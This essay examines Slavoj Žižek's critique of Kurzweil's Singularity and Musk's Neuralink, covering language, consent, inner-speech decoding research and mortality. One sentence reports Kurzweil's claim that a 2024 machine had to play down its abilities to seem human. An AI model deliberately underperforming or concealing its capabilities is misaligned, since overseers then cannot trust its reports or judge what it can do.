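# Slavoj Žižek's critique of the Singularity and Silicon Valley post-humanism

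## What Kurzweil and Musk propose, and how Žižek came to oppose it

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and people merge with it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea, which is now a central hope of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pursues a related aim through Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek has criticised both men in a series of texts since 2017. He argues that they wrongly expect people to stay much as they are after the change, and that they don't address who would control the machines. He does not claim that their technology is impossible.

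Szymaniec (2025), in *The Problem of Transhumanism in the Context of Individual Freedom and Dignity*, explains that Žižek draws on three thinkers. He takes from Karl Marx a criticism of capitalism as a whole system, and from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan the idea that language forms individuals but never fully captures them. He reads G. W. F. Hegel as a philosopher of failure, for whom people reach truth only through error.

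### Kurzweil's forecast and Musk's company

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes a future period in which technical change is so rapid that it transforms human life, and human intelligence merges with artificial intelligence. In a passage that Szymaniec quotes, he expects the nonbiological part of "our intelligence" to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind by the end of this century. By writing "our," Kurzweil counts the machine's intelligence as belonging to the people who merge with it.

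Kurzweil's reasoning starts from the price of computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recounts that Kurzweil noticed in the mid-1980s that the computing power a given sum could buy was growing even faster. He concluded that machines would eventually design better machines, and that progress would speed up sharply once people no longer slowed it down. The AI researcher I. J. Good had already predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Kurzweil fits it into a history of the universe in six epochs. The first begins with the formation of atoms, the fifth brings the first merging of biological and artificial intelligence, and the last is fully transhuman.

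In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a basic version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. He puts the Singularity at 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he keeps the 2045 date but treats 2029 as too cautious, since a machine in 2024 already had to play down its abilities to seem human. He writes that by 2045 people will extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, "into the cloud" and enlarge their minds millions of times over, with a digital backup to protect them from death.

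Musk founded Neuralink to develop implantable brain-computer interfaces, devices that record or stimulate brain activity and connect the brain to a computer. Nikolić and Bojić begin their study of the company with his 2016 remarks on the threat from artificial intelligence. Musk proposed to answer that threat with a closer union of people and machines, and he has since spoken of "consensual telepathy" between users.

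### Žižek's texts from 2017 to 2026

Žižek came to these proposals through economics. In *End of Capitalism, End of Humanity?* (2017), he takes up social theorist Jeremy Rifkin's claim that networks of free sharing are beginning to replace markets, and asks whether the same networks might end humanity as well as capitalism. In *Technology, Science, and "Post-Humanity"*, Sankowski and Harris (2019) read his book *Like a Thief in Broad Daylight* (2018) as a mostly dark account of changes in what counts as human under global capitalism, though they find hints in it that people might turn technology against the established order.

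Brain implants become Žižek's main concern in *The Digital Police State* (2019). He argues that the tracking of people's behaviour online, though important, is a smaller danger than the "wired brain", his term for a direct link from a person's mental processes to a digital machine and, through it, to other people. In *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020), he expands the article into a book and asks what such a link would do to people's standing as free individuals. *The Apocalypse of a Wired Brain* (2020), published in the journal *Critical Inquiry*, presents the argument again, with an abstract that repeats that of the 2019 article almost word for word.

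His column *The Post-Human Desert* (2023) turns from implants to artificial intelligence and the visions of a post-human world around it. In 2024, the New Statesman printed an extract from the book after Musk announced the first Neuralink implant in a human patient. In 2025, Žižek returned to one of the book's themes in a newsletter post, *Why We Remain Alive Also in a Dead Internet*, where he asks what advanced AI is doing to the gap between a person's inner life and the outside world.

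His 2026 texts are mainly about AI systems themselves. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk given in Munich in May, he denies that a chatbot can be a subject in his sense and asks what happens to the people who use one. *In the Court of the AI King*, from June, depicts the AI agent as a ruler who dominates the individual with a benevolent smile. *Why Containment Is Not Enough*, from August, lists uncontrolled AI development, ecological crisis and military self-destruction as three major threats to human survival.

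Žižek's titles outnumber his arguments because he reuses paragraphs freely. He told readers of the Munich talk that much of its material came from his earlier texts. The coffee joke discussed below appears in almost the same words in 2017 and 2019.

### The subject, the unconscious and ideological fantasy

Žižek separates the subject from the feelings, memories and plans that most people take it to include. His example is the scene in *Four Weddings and a Funeral* in which the hero, played by Hugh Grant, stammers and repeats himself as he tries to declare his love. A smooth declaration would have sounded recited, whereas the stammering convinces and shows the man's individuality. Žižek denies that the hero has a complete feeling inside him and only lacks the words for it. In Žižek's account, no finished self stands behind the words. Someone tries to put himself fully into language, "it fails,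 and this failure is the subject", as Žižek puts it in the Munich talk. The subject therefore has no content of its own. It is the empty point from which a person relates to experiences, and Lacan writes it as an S with a bar through it.

Žižek's argument about implants depends heavily on this distinction, but he has not used it consistently. In *The Digital Police State* he allows that feelings, fears and hopes might drown in a collective mental space, but holds that the empty point would survive at a small distance from it. He sees that distance as a source of both suffering and hope. In the Munich talk he takes the opposite view, saying that the subject would disappear in anyone fully immersed in Neuralink, leaving a loose collection of fantasies, memory traces and longings.

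For Žižek, the unconscious is a dimension of what people imply or leave out in what they say and think, rather than the store of hidden wishes and memories that the word usually means. He explains it with a joke from Ernst Lubitsch's film *Ninotchka*. A customer orders coffee without cream. The waiter apologises that there is no cream, only milk, and asks whether it could be coffee without milk. The customer would get the same black coffee either way, because the two orders differ only in what is missing, which no examination of the cup could reveal. The unconscious, Žižek writes, is like the milk in "coffee without milk". He then asks whether a machine that records every fact about a brain and its surroundings could ever register such a difference.

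The joke illustrates the idea better than it proves the limit. The difference lies in the conversation, not the cup, and a waiter's order pad can record it. When Žižek told an audience that programmers still struggle to reproduce the difference in code, as Festivaletteratura's *How a Myth Can Tell the Truth* reports, he made his point sound technical, and as a technical claim it is weak. His better argument, in the 2017 article, is that an absence can matter only to a subject. A machine might store both orders without either meaning anything to it. Whether that is so depends on the theory of the subject, which the joke cannot settle.

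Ideological fantasy, a concept from the Marxist side of Žižek's work, is a story that makes a social order bearable by hiding a conflict within it. *The Digital Police State* gives an example, though Žižek uses it there to show how a loss of freedom can pass for freedom. People who can no longer rely on long-term employment and must keep looking for insecure work are told that they can now reinvent themselves and discover unexpected talents. Those who believe this see their loss as an opportunity and have less reason to ask who benefits from the insecurity. Those in power need not have invented the story, since Žižek thinks ideology consists mainly of stories that people make up to deceive themselves.

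In 2017 Žižek asked whether the vision of post-humanity, a condition without basic features of human life such as mortality or a private inner life, is a fantasy of this kind. He reasoned that if becoming post-human would destroy subjectivity, the vision describes a danger. If some subject would remain, the vision is a fantasy based on too narrow an idea of what a human being is. By the 2023 column he no longer treated the two as alternatives, and feared that the fantasy hides the danger.

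### Why Žižek does not call the wired brain an illusion

Žižek calls the enthusiasts' vision of the future a fantasy, but he takes the technology seriously. In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, he writes that one should "resist the temptation" to declare the wired brain an illusion or something still far off, because that view is itself an escape from the threat. He thinks it lets sceptics stop thinking about what is coming, just as the promise of bliss does for believers. He holds that even a much more modest form of shared experience than the enthusiasts predict would change everything. Muñoz Morales (2023), in *Slavoj Žižek, Hegel y el cerebro conectado*, concludes that Žižek has no doubt that the Singularity and the linked brain will come, and that he asks only what will remain of humanity afterwards.

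New Savanna's *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?* (2020) objects that Žižek's starting point concedes far too much, and that there is nothing modest about the direct sharing of thoughts. The brain has no input or output ports through which a message could arrive marked as someone else's. Its neurons receive electrical and chemical pulses that are all alike, so a neuron cannot distinguish a pulse that began in the same skull from one that began in another. Joining two brains might therefore produce confusion rather than the communication Musk expects.

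This is a serious objection to linking brains to each other, but not to linking a brain to a machine, which has already been done in Neuralink's patients. Žižek calls such doubts an escape, but that does not answer the objection, since people can have good reasons for a belief that also comforts them. He is more careful in the 2020 article. Its abstract calls the scientific status of the idea "dubious, for the time being", and in the text he dismisses a vast collective experience, with everyone's awareness joined, as a dangerous myth. He does consider a network of machines that read mental states realistic. His arguments about shared minds are best read as conditional claims that, if brains could be linked in this way, the idea's promoters would be wrong about the result.

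### Two meanings of one word

In 2020 Žižek defined the Singularity as a "divine-like global space of shared awareness" and credited the idea to Kurzweil, who means something different by the term. According to Szymaniec, Žižek grants in *Hegel in a Wired Brain* that Kurzweil connects the Singularity mainly with artificial intelligence, and says that he himself is more interested in what would happen if machines joined human brains in one network. Žižek also uses the term inconsistently. In 2017 he described the Singularity as a digital power that would control and regulate individual lives, and in the talk that Festivaletteratura reports, he described it simply as the point at which AI overtakes the human brain.

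Žižek treats the Singularity as shared awareness, which Kurzweil's forecast does not require. Kurzweil describes a link between a person's brain and computers. Someone whose neocortex extended into the cloud might think a million times faster and still keep every thought private. Shared awareness requires the further assumption that brains which depend on the same machines would sooner or later be open to one another. This may well be right, and a common network would make it easier. But Žižek gets there by taking the wired brain "extrapolated to its extreme", which describes the step without arguing for it. In *The Digital Police State*, he himself follows the historian Yuval Noah Harari in listing immersion in the Singularity and the victory of highly intelligent machines without awareness as separate possibilities. Much of what Kurzweil predicts about machines is closer to the second,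 although Kurzweil expects them to be conscious.

So Žižek's objections that depend on minds being open to each other do not apply to Kurzweil's own definition. These include his worry that individuality would dissolve in a common awareness, and his question of what would happen when two people's shared experiences clashed. Another concern still partly applies, because it requires only a link between one brain and one computer. Žižek argues that people feel free in their thoughts because thoughts have no direct effect on the world, and that such a link would close the gap between the two.

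Žižek's central objection is that the Singularity is "not radical enough": Kurzweil assumes that people who have passed into it will go on acting as free and responsible individuals. This objection does not depend on the definition of the Singularity, and Kurzweil's 2024 book supports this reading of him. Kurzweil promises there, in lines that The New Republic quotes, that merging with AI will let humans be "truly responsible for who we are", and that people will make art, express love and share jokes as before, only better. A related objection is that human achievements grow out of mortality and failure and might not survive without them. This also applies to anyone who hopes to remove those limits, with or without a shared mind.

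The question of control also applies to Kurzweil, though for a different reason from the one Žižek usually gives. A mind that runs partly in the cloud runs on equipment that somebody owns. The New Republic criticizes Kurzweil for a general lack of suspicion about the motives of states and companies, and that criticism does not depend on brains being linked to one another. The arguments about shared thought apply better to Musk, who says that one person could pass a concept to another without speaking.

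## Musk's Neuralink and the promise of communication without words

Musk explained this idea to the blogger Tim Urban, who published the essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* on Wait But Why in April 2017. Žižek takes his quotations from that essay, which mixes Musk's statements with Urban's own speculation. Urban wrote one of the best-known lines in Žižek's account, although it sounds like Musk.

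### Musk's claims and Urban's additions

Musk's case rests on bandwidth, the rate at which a channel can carry information. He told Urban that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs, but that they enter information with two thumbs. Speech is also slow, and the brain has to run what Musk calls a "compression algorithm" to put an idea into words. The listener unpacks the words while guessing at the speaker's state of mind, and information is lost at each step. Two people with brain interfaces could skip both steps. Musk calls this "consensual telepathy" and says they would need words only to "add a little flair". His example is a bouquet of flowers, which he can picture clearly but would need many words to describe even roughly.

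Urban asked whether everyone would then be able to know what he was thinking. Musk assured him that they wouldn't. "You would have to will it," he said, just as you have to will your mouth to talk.

Žižek quotes these claims accurately but is less careful with a line about sex. He credits the telepathy quotation to "Musk himself" and goes straight on to the suggestion that people could save a great sexual experience in the cloud or send it to a friend. He doesn't name the author of this suggestion, and only an endnote gives Wait But Why as the source of his unattributed quotations, so most readers will take the line for Musk's. Urban wrote it as part of a list of things people might do once they could record their senses, right after the example of a basketball player who lets fans watch a game through his eyes.

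Urban based such scenes partly on his talks with Musk, so they have some connection to the project. But he also describes how hard it was to get Neuralink's staff to talk about the distant future. The correction doesn't affect Žižek's argument about language, which relies only on what Musk did say. Žižek's remarks on shared sex, however, respond to a blogger's speculation, so we can learn little from them about the company's plans.

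### Whether thoughts come before words

Before he turns to language, Žižek considers a more basic objection from externalist theories of consciousness, which hold that experience depends on a person's body and dealings with others as well as the brain. On this view, a machine that copied only the brain processes would miss most of the experience. Žižek finds this inconclusive. He replies that whatever the body and its surroundings contribute must register in the brain, so a copy of the brain processes might be enough to give someone else the same experience. He mentions people who feel a limb they no longer have. His reply grants Musk, for the sake of argument, that experiences could be shared.

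Žižek's own objection is to the idea that language compresses thought. Musk assumes that thoughts are complete in the mind and that putting them into words damages them, whereas Žižek suggests that language makes them what they are. Before someone puts a thought into words, there is only "a confused inner intention", and people learn what they wanted to say by saying it. Words also shape perception. A person who sees a gun sees one particular object, but the general word "gun" brings with it everything the person associates with guns, and this gives the sight its meaning. If Žižek is right, a link that bypassed language would transmit the confused intention that exists before the thought is formed.

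People do sometimes discover an opinion by writing it down. But they also reject a word because it isn't what they meant, which they could hardly do if they had meant nothing definite beforehand. Žižek allows for some intention before words, so he and Musk differ over how much that intention contains. That probably varies with the kind of thought. A legal argument barely exists without its wording, but a person can picture Musk's bouquet in detail without forming a sentence. Žižek's example of the gun shows that words add meaning to what someone sees, but not that they supply the picture.

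Žižek then concedes that even if people think in words, Neuralink could record those words as they pass through the mind. The company would only have to drop Musk's premise that thoughts are independent of language. So Žižek makes a stronger claim, that poorer means of expression can enrich what someone expresses, which would make some of the loss Musk wants to repair a gain.

### The grey pencil and the declaration of love

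Žižek takes his first example from Hegel, who noticed that small children like to draw in colour and that older ones prefer a plain grey pencil. Hegel thought that giving up colour lets children express something more intellectual, whereas the humanist educators Žižek describes blame schools for stifling their creativity. Žižek doesn't explain how giving up colour has the effect Hegel claims, but his remarks about the gun suggest an answer. A grey outline of a house leaves out much of what belongs to one house only, so it can stand for houses in general, just as the word "gun" can stand for guns in general. Musk is right that putting a thought into words loses detail, but without some loss of detail there would be no general concepts to send.

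The example is incomplete as an argument against Neuralink. Hegel's children chose the pencil even though they could use colours, which shows that a poorer medium is worth having. Musk can accept that, since people with implants could still talk. Žižek would have to show that people who could share impressions directly would stop putting them into words. Musk's remark about flair suggests that he expects this himself, but people kept drawing after photography was invented.

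The hero of *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, whose stammer makes his declaration of love convincing, is a different kind of case. Žižek then turns to individuality. Urban reports that nearly all the experts he asked expected people with brain links to remain individuals, because technology has so far strengthened individuality. Žižek accepts this observation but attributes it to technology putting more layers between people, and even between a person and their own image on a screen. A direct link would remove those layers.

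The film scene is a better argument against Musk than the pencil, for a reason Žižek doesn't give. A declaration of love is an act as well as a message. The hero takes a risk by speaking, and the woman he loves can see him take it. If she received his feeling through an implant, she would know more about his state of mind, but he would not have declared anything. Musk could reply that the hero's stammer is useful as evidence only because she can't look inside him, and that direct access would be better evidence. That is a fair reply about sincerity, but it doesn't address the risk the hero takes by speaking.

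### Whether people would know that they were connected

Musk's promise of consent depends on people keeping some distance from the device, and Žižek asks how Musk knows that they would. He points out that a brain-computer interface, strictly speaking, records the neural processes that accompany thoughts rather than the thoughts themselves, and nobody perceives their own neural processes. A person might therefore not notice that the device was on, or that others could follow their inner life. Žižek considers this more likely than Musk's version, and he dismisses as utopian the idea that people can connect and disconnect their own brains. He also suggests that people might go on feeling like individuals while someone else steered them, which would make the link an ideal means of political control.

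Žižek infers too quickly that because people don't perceive their neurons, they wouldn't notice a connection to a device. People don't perceive the neurons that move their mouths either, yet they know when they are speaking because they hear their voice and feel their lips move. Users can easily notice a connection when the device does something they can perceive, such as putting text on a screen, but not when it records silently. Žižek's argument therefore works against a device that records without showing the user what it has picked up, while Musk's comparison with the mouth fits a device that responds only to a deliberate attempt to speak.

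In the same Wait But Why essay, Urban comes close to Žižek's worry. He warns that a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without their knowledge. He also imagines, as a benefit, users who can't tell whether a fact came from their own memory or from the cloud.

On the blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon objects to the idea of thought-sharing that brains have no input or output ports, that neural pulses are all alike, and that a neuron can't determine whether its own pulse is going to another part of the same brain or to a distant brain. If he is right, people have no built-in way to send or withhold a thought. His objection makes telepathy less plausible, but it supports Žižek's doubt about consent, because if a link did work, its users could not rely on the pulses themselves to show what was coming in or going out.

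The objection isn't decisive. Pulses from the eyes and ears are alike too, and the brain tells sights from sounds by which nerves carry them. A person might learn to recognise signals that always reached the same small area of the brain. But this would help them detect only signals entering the brain, not a device recording its activity.

### What a decoder can read

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether an implant could pick up words that its user didn't intend to say. Their four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, including speech. Three had ALS, a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles, and one had suffered a stroke. Most speech implants work with attempted speech, in which the user tries to say the words aloud and software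 turns the resulting signals into text. The researchers wanted to know whether inner speech, which a person only imagines, also produces readable signals in the motor cortex.

In one study, inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech. Three participants imagined whole sentences while a decoder translated them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rate was between 14% and 33%, depending on the participant. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, it ranged from 26% to 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort.

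In the experiments that matter most for consent, nobody asked the participants to use inner speech. One woman memorised a series of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the researchers could identify each arrow better than chance from signals in a speech area, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a drawing made of lines. As two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the decoder produced rose. When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

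These results support Žižek's view that a device can pick up inner words a person does not intend to share. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech recognised inner speech better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might pick it up by accident. The researchers decoded the recordings of free thought afterwards, which points to a further problem for Musk's promise. Once someone has stored the signals, the user's earlier choice not to share a thought does not protect it from a better decoder.

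The study also gives some support to Musk's comparison with the mouth. Kunz and colleagues found an extra signal in attempted speech, which they call "motor intent", even in a man who can move only his eyes. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. It then produced very little when participants imagined sentences and still decoded attempted speech well, although the researchers tested this only on existing recordings. For people who want to use inner speech, they built a system that stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword phrase, which according to PsyPost was "chitty chitty bang bang". In live tests with one participant, the system was right about whether she had thought of the phrase 98.75% of the time.

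So Žižek was wrong to call it utopian to think users might operate the switch themselves. But the switch is part of the software. Even when the system is locked, the electrodes keep recording and the software has to process inner speech to detect the keyword. The lock controls only what the system translates. Someone with access to the software could remove the lock, and the user might not feel any change. Musk described consent as if it came with any brain link, but engineers have to build it in and users have to trust that it is still there.

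The evidence on language is mixed. The decoders recognise speech sounds and assemble them into words, which confirms Žižek's concession that a device could record inner words but does not support Musk's idea of sending concepts without words. However, the woman who memorised the arrows could also remember them as pictures when the researchers asked her to. She made no mistakes with either method, and the speech area carried more information about the arrows when she used words. At least some thinking seems possible without inner speech, which counts against Žižek's flat statement that "we think in words". But remembering three arrows is a simple task, and Kunz and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far thought depends on language.

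### Neuralink's trials and the distance to telepathy

In *The Merge*, Vance describes Neuralink's first implant, on January 28, 2024, when a robot sewed electrode threads into the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Neuralink calls its work on cursor control "Telepathy", although the user communicates only with a computer.

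A separate Neuralink trial, VOICE, aims to restore speech. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes its third participant, a man named Terry. Despite the headline, the system works with attempted speech. The implant records on 3,000 channels while Terry tries to talk, and software produces the words in a copy of his voice. A video from September ends with him telling his wife, "I, I love you." This closely resembles the scene in *Four Weddings*, but a listener can't tell from the sound whether Terry or the decoder repeated the word, and if it was the decoder, the repetition isn't evidence of his feelings.

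Neuralink has also worked with inner speech. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that another ALS patient, Kenneth Shock, demonstrated this in March 2026. The company had not published accuracy figures, so nobody could compare its results with those of Kunz and colleagues.

The best results so far are for attempted speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) covers a study of Casey Harrell, who has ALS. He used an implant from the University of California, Davis, every day for two years and works full time with it. Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (2026) adds that Harrell used the system at home without researchers operating it, and that it speaks in a synthetic version of his former voice. By comparison, the large-vocabulary inner-speech decoder got at least a quarter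 of the words wrong.

In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's research and that people with ALS may be eligible for the new trial. In 2017, Musk said that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said this wouldn't happen. More than nine years later, Neuralink is still testing its implants on people with serious neurological conditions.

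None of these devices lets one person share another's experience. Each reads signals from a single brain and turns them into cursor movements or words that other people see or hear. Terry's wife, for example, hears a spoken sentence. Telepathy in Musk's sense would require a second implant to produce the right activity in the receiver's brain. Benzon's objection applies to this step, which Neuralink's trials have not tested.

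Researchers would also need to know what to send. Kunz and colleagues could train their decoders because they gave participants sentences to imagine and matched the signals to those words. For Musk's bouquet, researchers might do something similar by showing both people the same flowers. They could not show them an abstract concept, and the obvious way to tell both people which concept to think of is to name it.

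## Kurzweil's Singularity and the promise of immortality and a shared mind

Musk wants implants to carry messages between people, while Kurzweil wants them to help people outlive their bodies. Žižek's central argument addresses Kurzweil's hope. It concerns what makes people creative, so it doesn't depend on whether telepathy works.

### Long lives, backups and brains in the cloud

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that people "will be able to live as long as we want", which he calls subtly different from living forever. He kept to this distinction when the host of Science Friday recalled him imagining that people might live forever, replying that this was not exactly his claim. He predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes.

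In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that drugs discovered with AI will keep many people alive through the 2020s, and that the most diligent and informed will reach longevity escape velocity around 2030. During the 2030s, he expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to destroy germs and regulate hormones and nutrients, so that people can largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the decade. Around the time of the Singularity, he expects the part of people's thinking that runs in the cloud to have grown enough to simulate the biological part and copy all of it, creating a digital backup.

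Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, since a person with a rising life expectancy can still die in an accident. The backup comes much closer to immortality, and Kurzweil thinks it may be almost impossible to destroy every copy of a person. But if people can delete their own files, someone might trick or force them into doing it, and if they can't, they lose an important freedom. He is optimistic that safeguards like those on nuclear weapons will help. His promise of survival still has a large gap, because he doesn't say whether the restored person would be the same one who died, and calls that a question for philosophy.

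Kurzweil predicts something like shared awareness, although it isn't part of his definition of the Singularity. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects nanorobots to provide "direct brain-to-brain communication over the Internet" and to let people beam their experiences to one another. In the book itself, he writes that a million machines could become one and then separate again. He adds that humans call this falling in love, but that their ability to do it is "fleeting and unreliable". Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, also finds a collective, networked consciousness in Kurzweil's 2024 book. Žižek's questions about joined minds are therefore relevant to Kurzweil's wider forecast.

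### The argument from obstacles

In *The Digital Police State*, Žižek argues in four steps:

1. Humanity's highest achievements are rooted in its limits, namely failure, mortality and the sexuality that goes with mortality.
2. People experience these limits as obstacles to a higher existence.
3. They have an idea of that higher existence only because the obstacle stands in its way.
4. Whoever removes the obstacle therefore also loses what it seemed to block.

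He concludes that something new would emerge from the Singularity, but that it would not be human creativity freed from death and sex.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Žižek supports with examples from love. In the medieval tradition of courtly love, the lover endlessly postpones sex with his lady. Žižek remarks that nothing could be more stupid as a way to reproduce, yet it became the model of high eroticism. Without the delay that seems to keep him from what he wants, the lover would want something much more ordinary.

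Žižek then imagines a device that stimulates the brain's pleasure neurons and produces a stronger orgasm than the body could on its own. He suspects its user would feel a loss, which he compares to melancholy. In his reading of Freud, melancholy is the state in which we have what we desired but have lost what made us desire it. In *Is There A Post-Human Sexuality?*, Žižek (2024) extends the point to sex toys and digital pornography, which offer pleasure without another person. He argues that desire goes numb where everything is permitted.

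Žižek calls the Singularity "not radical enough" because Kurzweil removes human limits but expects to keep what Žižek thinks depends on them. Kurzweil even predicts that civilisation will become "more exemplary of what we regard as human". In Žižek's view, Kurzweil has imagined an enormous change in people's powers but almost none in what they would want or value.

### How much the argument proves

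Žižek's argument that creativity needs mortality has little force against a longer life that still ends. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) highlights Kurzweil's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. That person would still be mortal, and would have centuries in which to fail and fall in love. The argument does apply to backing up a mind, which would make death optional.

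Žižek's argument works only if all the important limits disappear, and they might not. A mind that works a million times faster can still fail to prove a theorem or win someone's affection. Kurzweil defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations, and such a species will always need some limits to overcome. He concedes that many hundreds of years of life with no other change would bring "a deep ennui", but he expects growing intelligence to keep life changing. He and Žižek therefore agree that more time is not enough, but disagree about whether new obstacles could replace the old ones.

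Sarosiek makes a stronger case for mortality in particular. She argues that a body that can die has to care about what sustains or threatens it, whereas an immortal being might process information forever without anything mattering to it. But people care about many things besides their own survival, and someone who could not die could still lose a friend or see their life's work fail.

Žižek also conflates two ways a good thing can depend on an obstacle. Champagne, in his telling, began as a failed fermentation that winemakers sold as a success. They now produce it on purpose, so it no longer needs the failure. Courtly love is different because the delay is part of what it is, and courage likewise requires danger. But a mathematical proof is just as good if its author was never going to die. Žižek would have to show that our highest achievements are mostly like courtly love, and he doesn't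 examine whether they are.

Žižek concludes that these goods would change, which doesn't mean that people would be worse off. He says the passage could be "a new beginning of something we cannot yet imagine". His conclusion is a good reply to Kurzweil's confidence that people will go on much as before. But it is a reason to refuse the change only if what we would lose is worth more than what we would gain, and Žižek has no way to compare the two.

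### The reversal test and the dignity of imperfection

People who praise a human limit may simply be used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for this bias. EA Forum's *The reversal test* quotes their rule, which says that anyone who thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If that seems bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. Only a few of the possible values can be the best ones, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were among them. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to intelligence and find that the case for enhancing it, judged by its consequences, is very strong. LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies it to lifespan, arguing that those who oppose longer lives should either accept that shorter ones would be better or give strong reasons for thinking the present length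 ideal.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied Bostrom and Ord's test to Žižek. They published it thirteen years before *The Digital Police State*, and Szymaniec, who defends Žižek's argument, doesn't mention it. To test the claim that mortality makes great achievements possible, we can ask whether people would achieve more if they all died at forty. Hardly anyone thinks they would. A critic who used Žižek's argument to oppose lives of 150 years would therefore have to explain why the present length is about right, and Žižek doesn't explain this.

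Bostrom and Ord's reversal test doesn't apply to Žižek's claim about the end of death, because they designed it for quantities that can go up or down and his claim is about whether people die at all. He also says only that the consequences would differ from what Kurzweil expects, not that they would be bad overall.

Szymaniec uses the argument more positively. Legal thinkers have usually tied human dignity to free choice, the rule against treating people as mere objects, or the conditions of a decent life, and Szymaniec adds imperfection to this list. If Hegel, as Žižek reads him, is right about error, a person who could not err could not develop either. Szymaniec infers that law must acknowledge human imperfection if it is to take dignity seriously. Žižek never speaks of human dignity, which Szymaniec attributes to Žižek's Marxism.

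The proposal is attractive because it would prevent anyone from treating unenhanced people as defective versions of the enhanced. It is weaker as an objection to enhancement, since doctors correct imperfections every day without offending anyone's dignity. Szymaniec also considers his view compatible with that of the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who based human dignity on the freedom to choose one's own condition. But Pico's Adam can use this freedom to rise to the divine as well as to sink to the level of the animals. If dignity includes that freedom, Kurzweil can appeal to it too.

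### The torturer and the shared mind

Žižek also objects to the idea of one mind shared by everyone. He first imagines feeling what his partner feels during sex. Then he replaces the lover with a sadist who feels what his torture victim feels. The sadist might take extra pleasure in feeling the victim's suffering, or the two experiences might clash and cause some kind of breakdown. Žižek suggests that shared experience must always have limits, and that stretching them too far would turn it into a nightmare.

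He leaves both outcomes open, but either would count against a complete merger. A torturer who enjoys the pain isn't feeling it as the victim does, because the victim wants it to stop. If he did, he could hardly go on enjoying it. A defender of the shared mind could reply that one mind often holds conflicting feelings, as when a marathon runner wants both to stop and to finish. But the runner can weigh both wishes against a single set of aims, and the torturer and his victim have no aims in common.

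The example is a useful correction to Kurzweil, who used love to illustrate the joining of minds, because a network that linked everyone would also link people who hate each other.

Žižek proposes thinking of many conflicting singularities instead of a single divine one. He compares this to how the mathematician Georg Cantor replaced the idea of one infinity with many. The comparison is loose, since Cantor's infinities differ in size but don't conflict. The proposal also challenges Kurzweil less than Žižek suggests. Machines that can join and separate again need not form one permanent mind, so the example of the torturer is mainly an objection to the New Age vision of a single global consciousness.

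### Beckett's narrator and the surviving subject

In his essay for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek also proposes "a risky hypothesis" that people who entered the Singularity might end up completely alone. He reasons that a self exists in contrast to others, so a person who lost that contrast would lose the others too. His model is the narrator of Samuel Beckett's novel *The Unnamable*, who cannot stop talking and believes that his words come from somebody else. Unlike Descartes, who reasoned from his own thinking to God and an orderly world, the narrator never gets past the beginning and stays among hallucinated voices.

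He also borrows two figures the narrator invents. Mahood exists only as long as others perceive him, and Worm is matter without a mind. Žižek suggests that someone in the Singularity would be both at once: a stream of thoughts that belong to no one, and a part of the machine that knows it is a part.

Beckett's novel can't tell us what a linked brain would feel like, but the hypothesis raises a possibility that enthusiasts overlook, that connecting people's brains could leave them more isolated. It fits badly with Žižek's other guess, that their experiences might clash, because a clash requires other people and Beckett's narrator can't be sure that there are any. Žižek presents both as "what if" questions and doesn't choose between them.

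In both texts, Žižek expects the subject to survive as an empty point. He bases this on what he calls "the loss of a loss", which he illustrates with Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. Scottie mourns a woman named Madeleine and makes another woman, Judy, look like her. Then he discovers that Judy had been playing Madeleine from the start. The woman he mourned was never real, so he has lost even his loss, and Žižek thinks this leaves him emptier than before. Similarly, Žižek expects that people in the Singularity who no longer lacked anything would miss the lack itself, and the subject would survive as this absence.

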